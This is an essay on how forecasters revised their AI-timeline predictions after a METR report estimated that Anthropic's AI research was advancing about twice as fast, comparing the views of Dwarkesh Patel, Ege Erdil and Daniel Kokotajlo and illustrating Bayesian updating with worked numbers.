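METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is close to a natural test of who changes their mind. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 people, and that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

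A reader could reasonably change their mind a lot or a little in response. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

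Some of the news was also old, since Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Mowshowitz therefore thought that many people who changed their forecasts in November were making a change they should have made earlier, and asked what they had expected METR to find. He thought they had moved in the right direction, though some had gone too far.

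This criticism is fair when it is aimed at people who already believed Anthropic. But others had discounted its August statement because the company was about to sell shares. They could react without inconsistency when METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion.

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic set its own threshold in advance. Its July safety policy defined "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Because the definition was written down, outsiders could check whether progress had met it. However, a single threshold separates 1.97 times the earlier rate from 2.03 times, although the two results are practically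 the same.

### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's report, months of debates, and AI's progress in fields where people can check the answers, such as mathematics. He says he changed his mind over three months, so METR's report can explain only part of the change.

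A reader objected that Patel couldn't have a real job that used AI every day, because the reader had one and saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and that he still thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. His new forecast depends on AI taking over AI research first. He and the reader both expect today's AI to disappoint in ordinary jobs, so the reader's experience shouldn't change either one's mind.

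Ege Erdil, one of the three critics of doom from Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo three weeks after METR's report. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil put even odds on full automation by 2040. Full automation goes well beyond matching experts, so his date is closer to Patel's than it looks.

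Neither Patel nor Erdil seems to have said beforehand how a report like METR's would affect him. *AI 2027*'s forecasters came closest, since their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the length of tasks that AI can complete, gave a slowdown in 2026–27 as its best guess. It also said 2026 should bring substantial evidence, which commits it to looking again, but it didn't attach a number to that commitment.

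Erdil's 20% can't show that he ignored the evidence. Suppose two forecasters both think METR's findings are three times as likely if AI will surpass every expert before 2029 as they are if it won't. One starts at about 8% and ends at 20%, and the other starts at 25% and ends at 50%. Both gave the findings the same weight, but someone who saw only their final forecasts might think that one of them had ignored the findings.

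Erdil has also made predictions for 2027, as he and his colleagues wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to do. By then he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and can control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions would distinguish his view from that of someone who expects AI to stall, but they do little to distinguish it from that of Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027 and would hardly be surprised if they came true.

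Their forecasts for 2029 imply a test of whether each man changes his mind. Suppose Erdil divides his 20% equally between 2027 and 2028. If 2027 passes without such AI, he should lower his forecast to 10 / 90, or about 11%. Suppose Kokotajlo gives 60%, with 40 points on 2027 and 20 on 2028. In the same situation, he should drop to 20 / 60, or about 33%. Other news during the year could justify different numbers, but if either man still holds his old figure in January 2028 and can't name any such news, his critics will have grounds for saying he doesn't change his mind.
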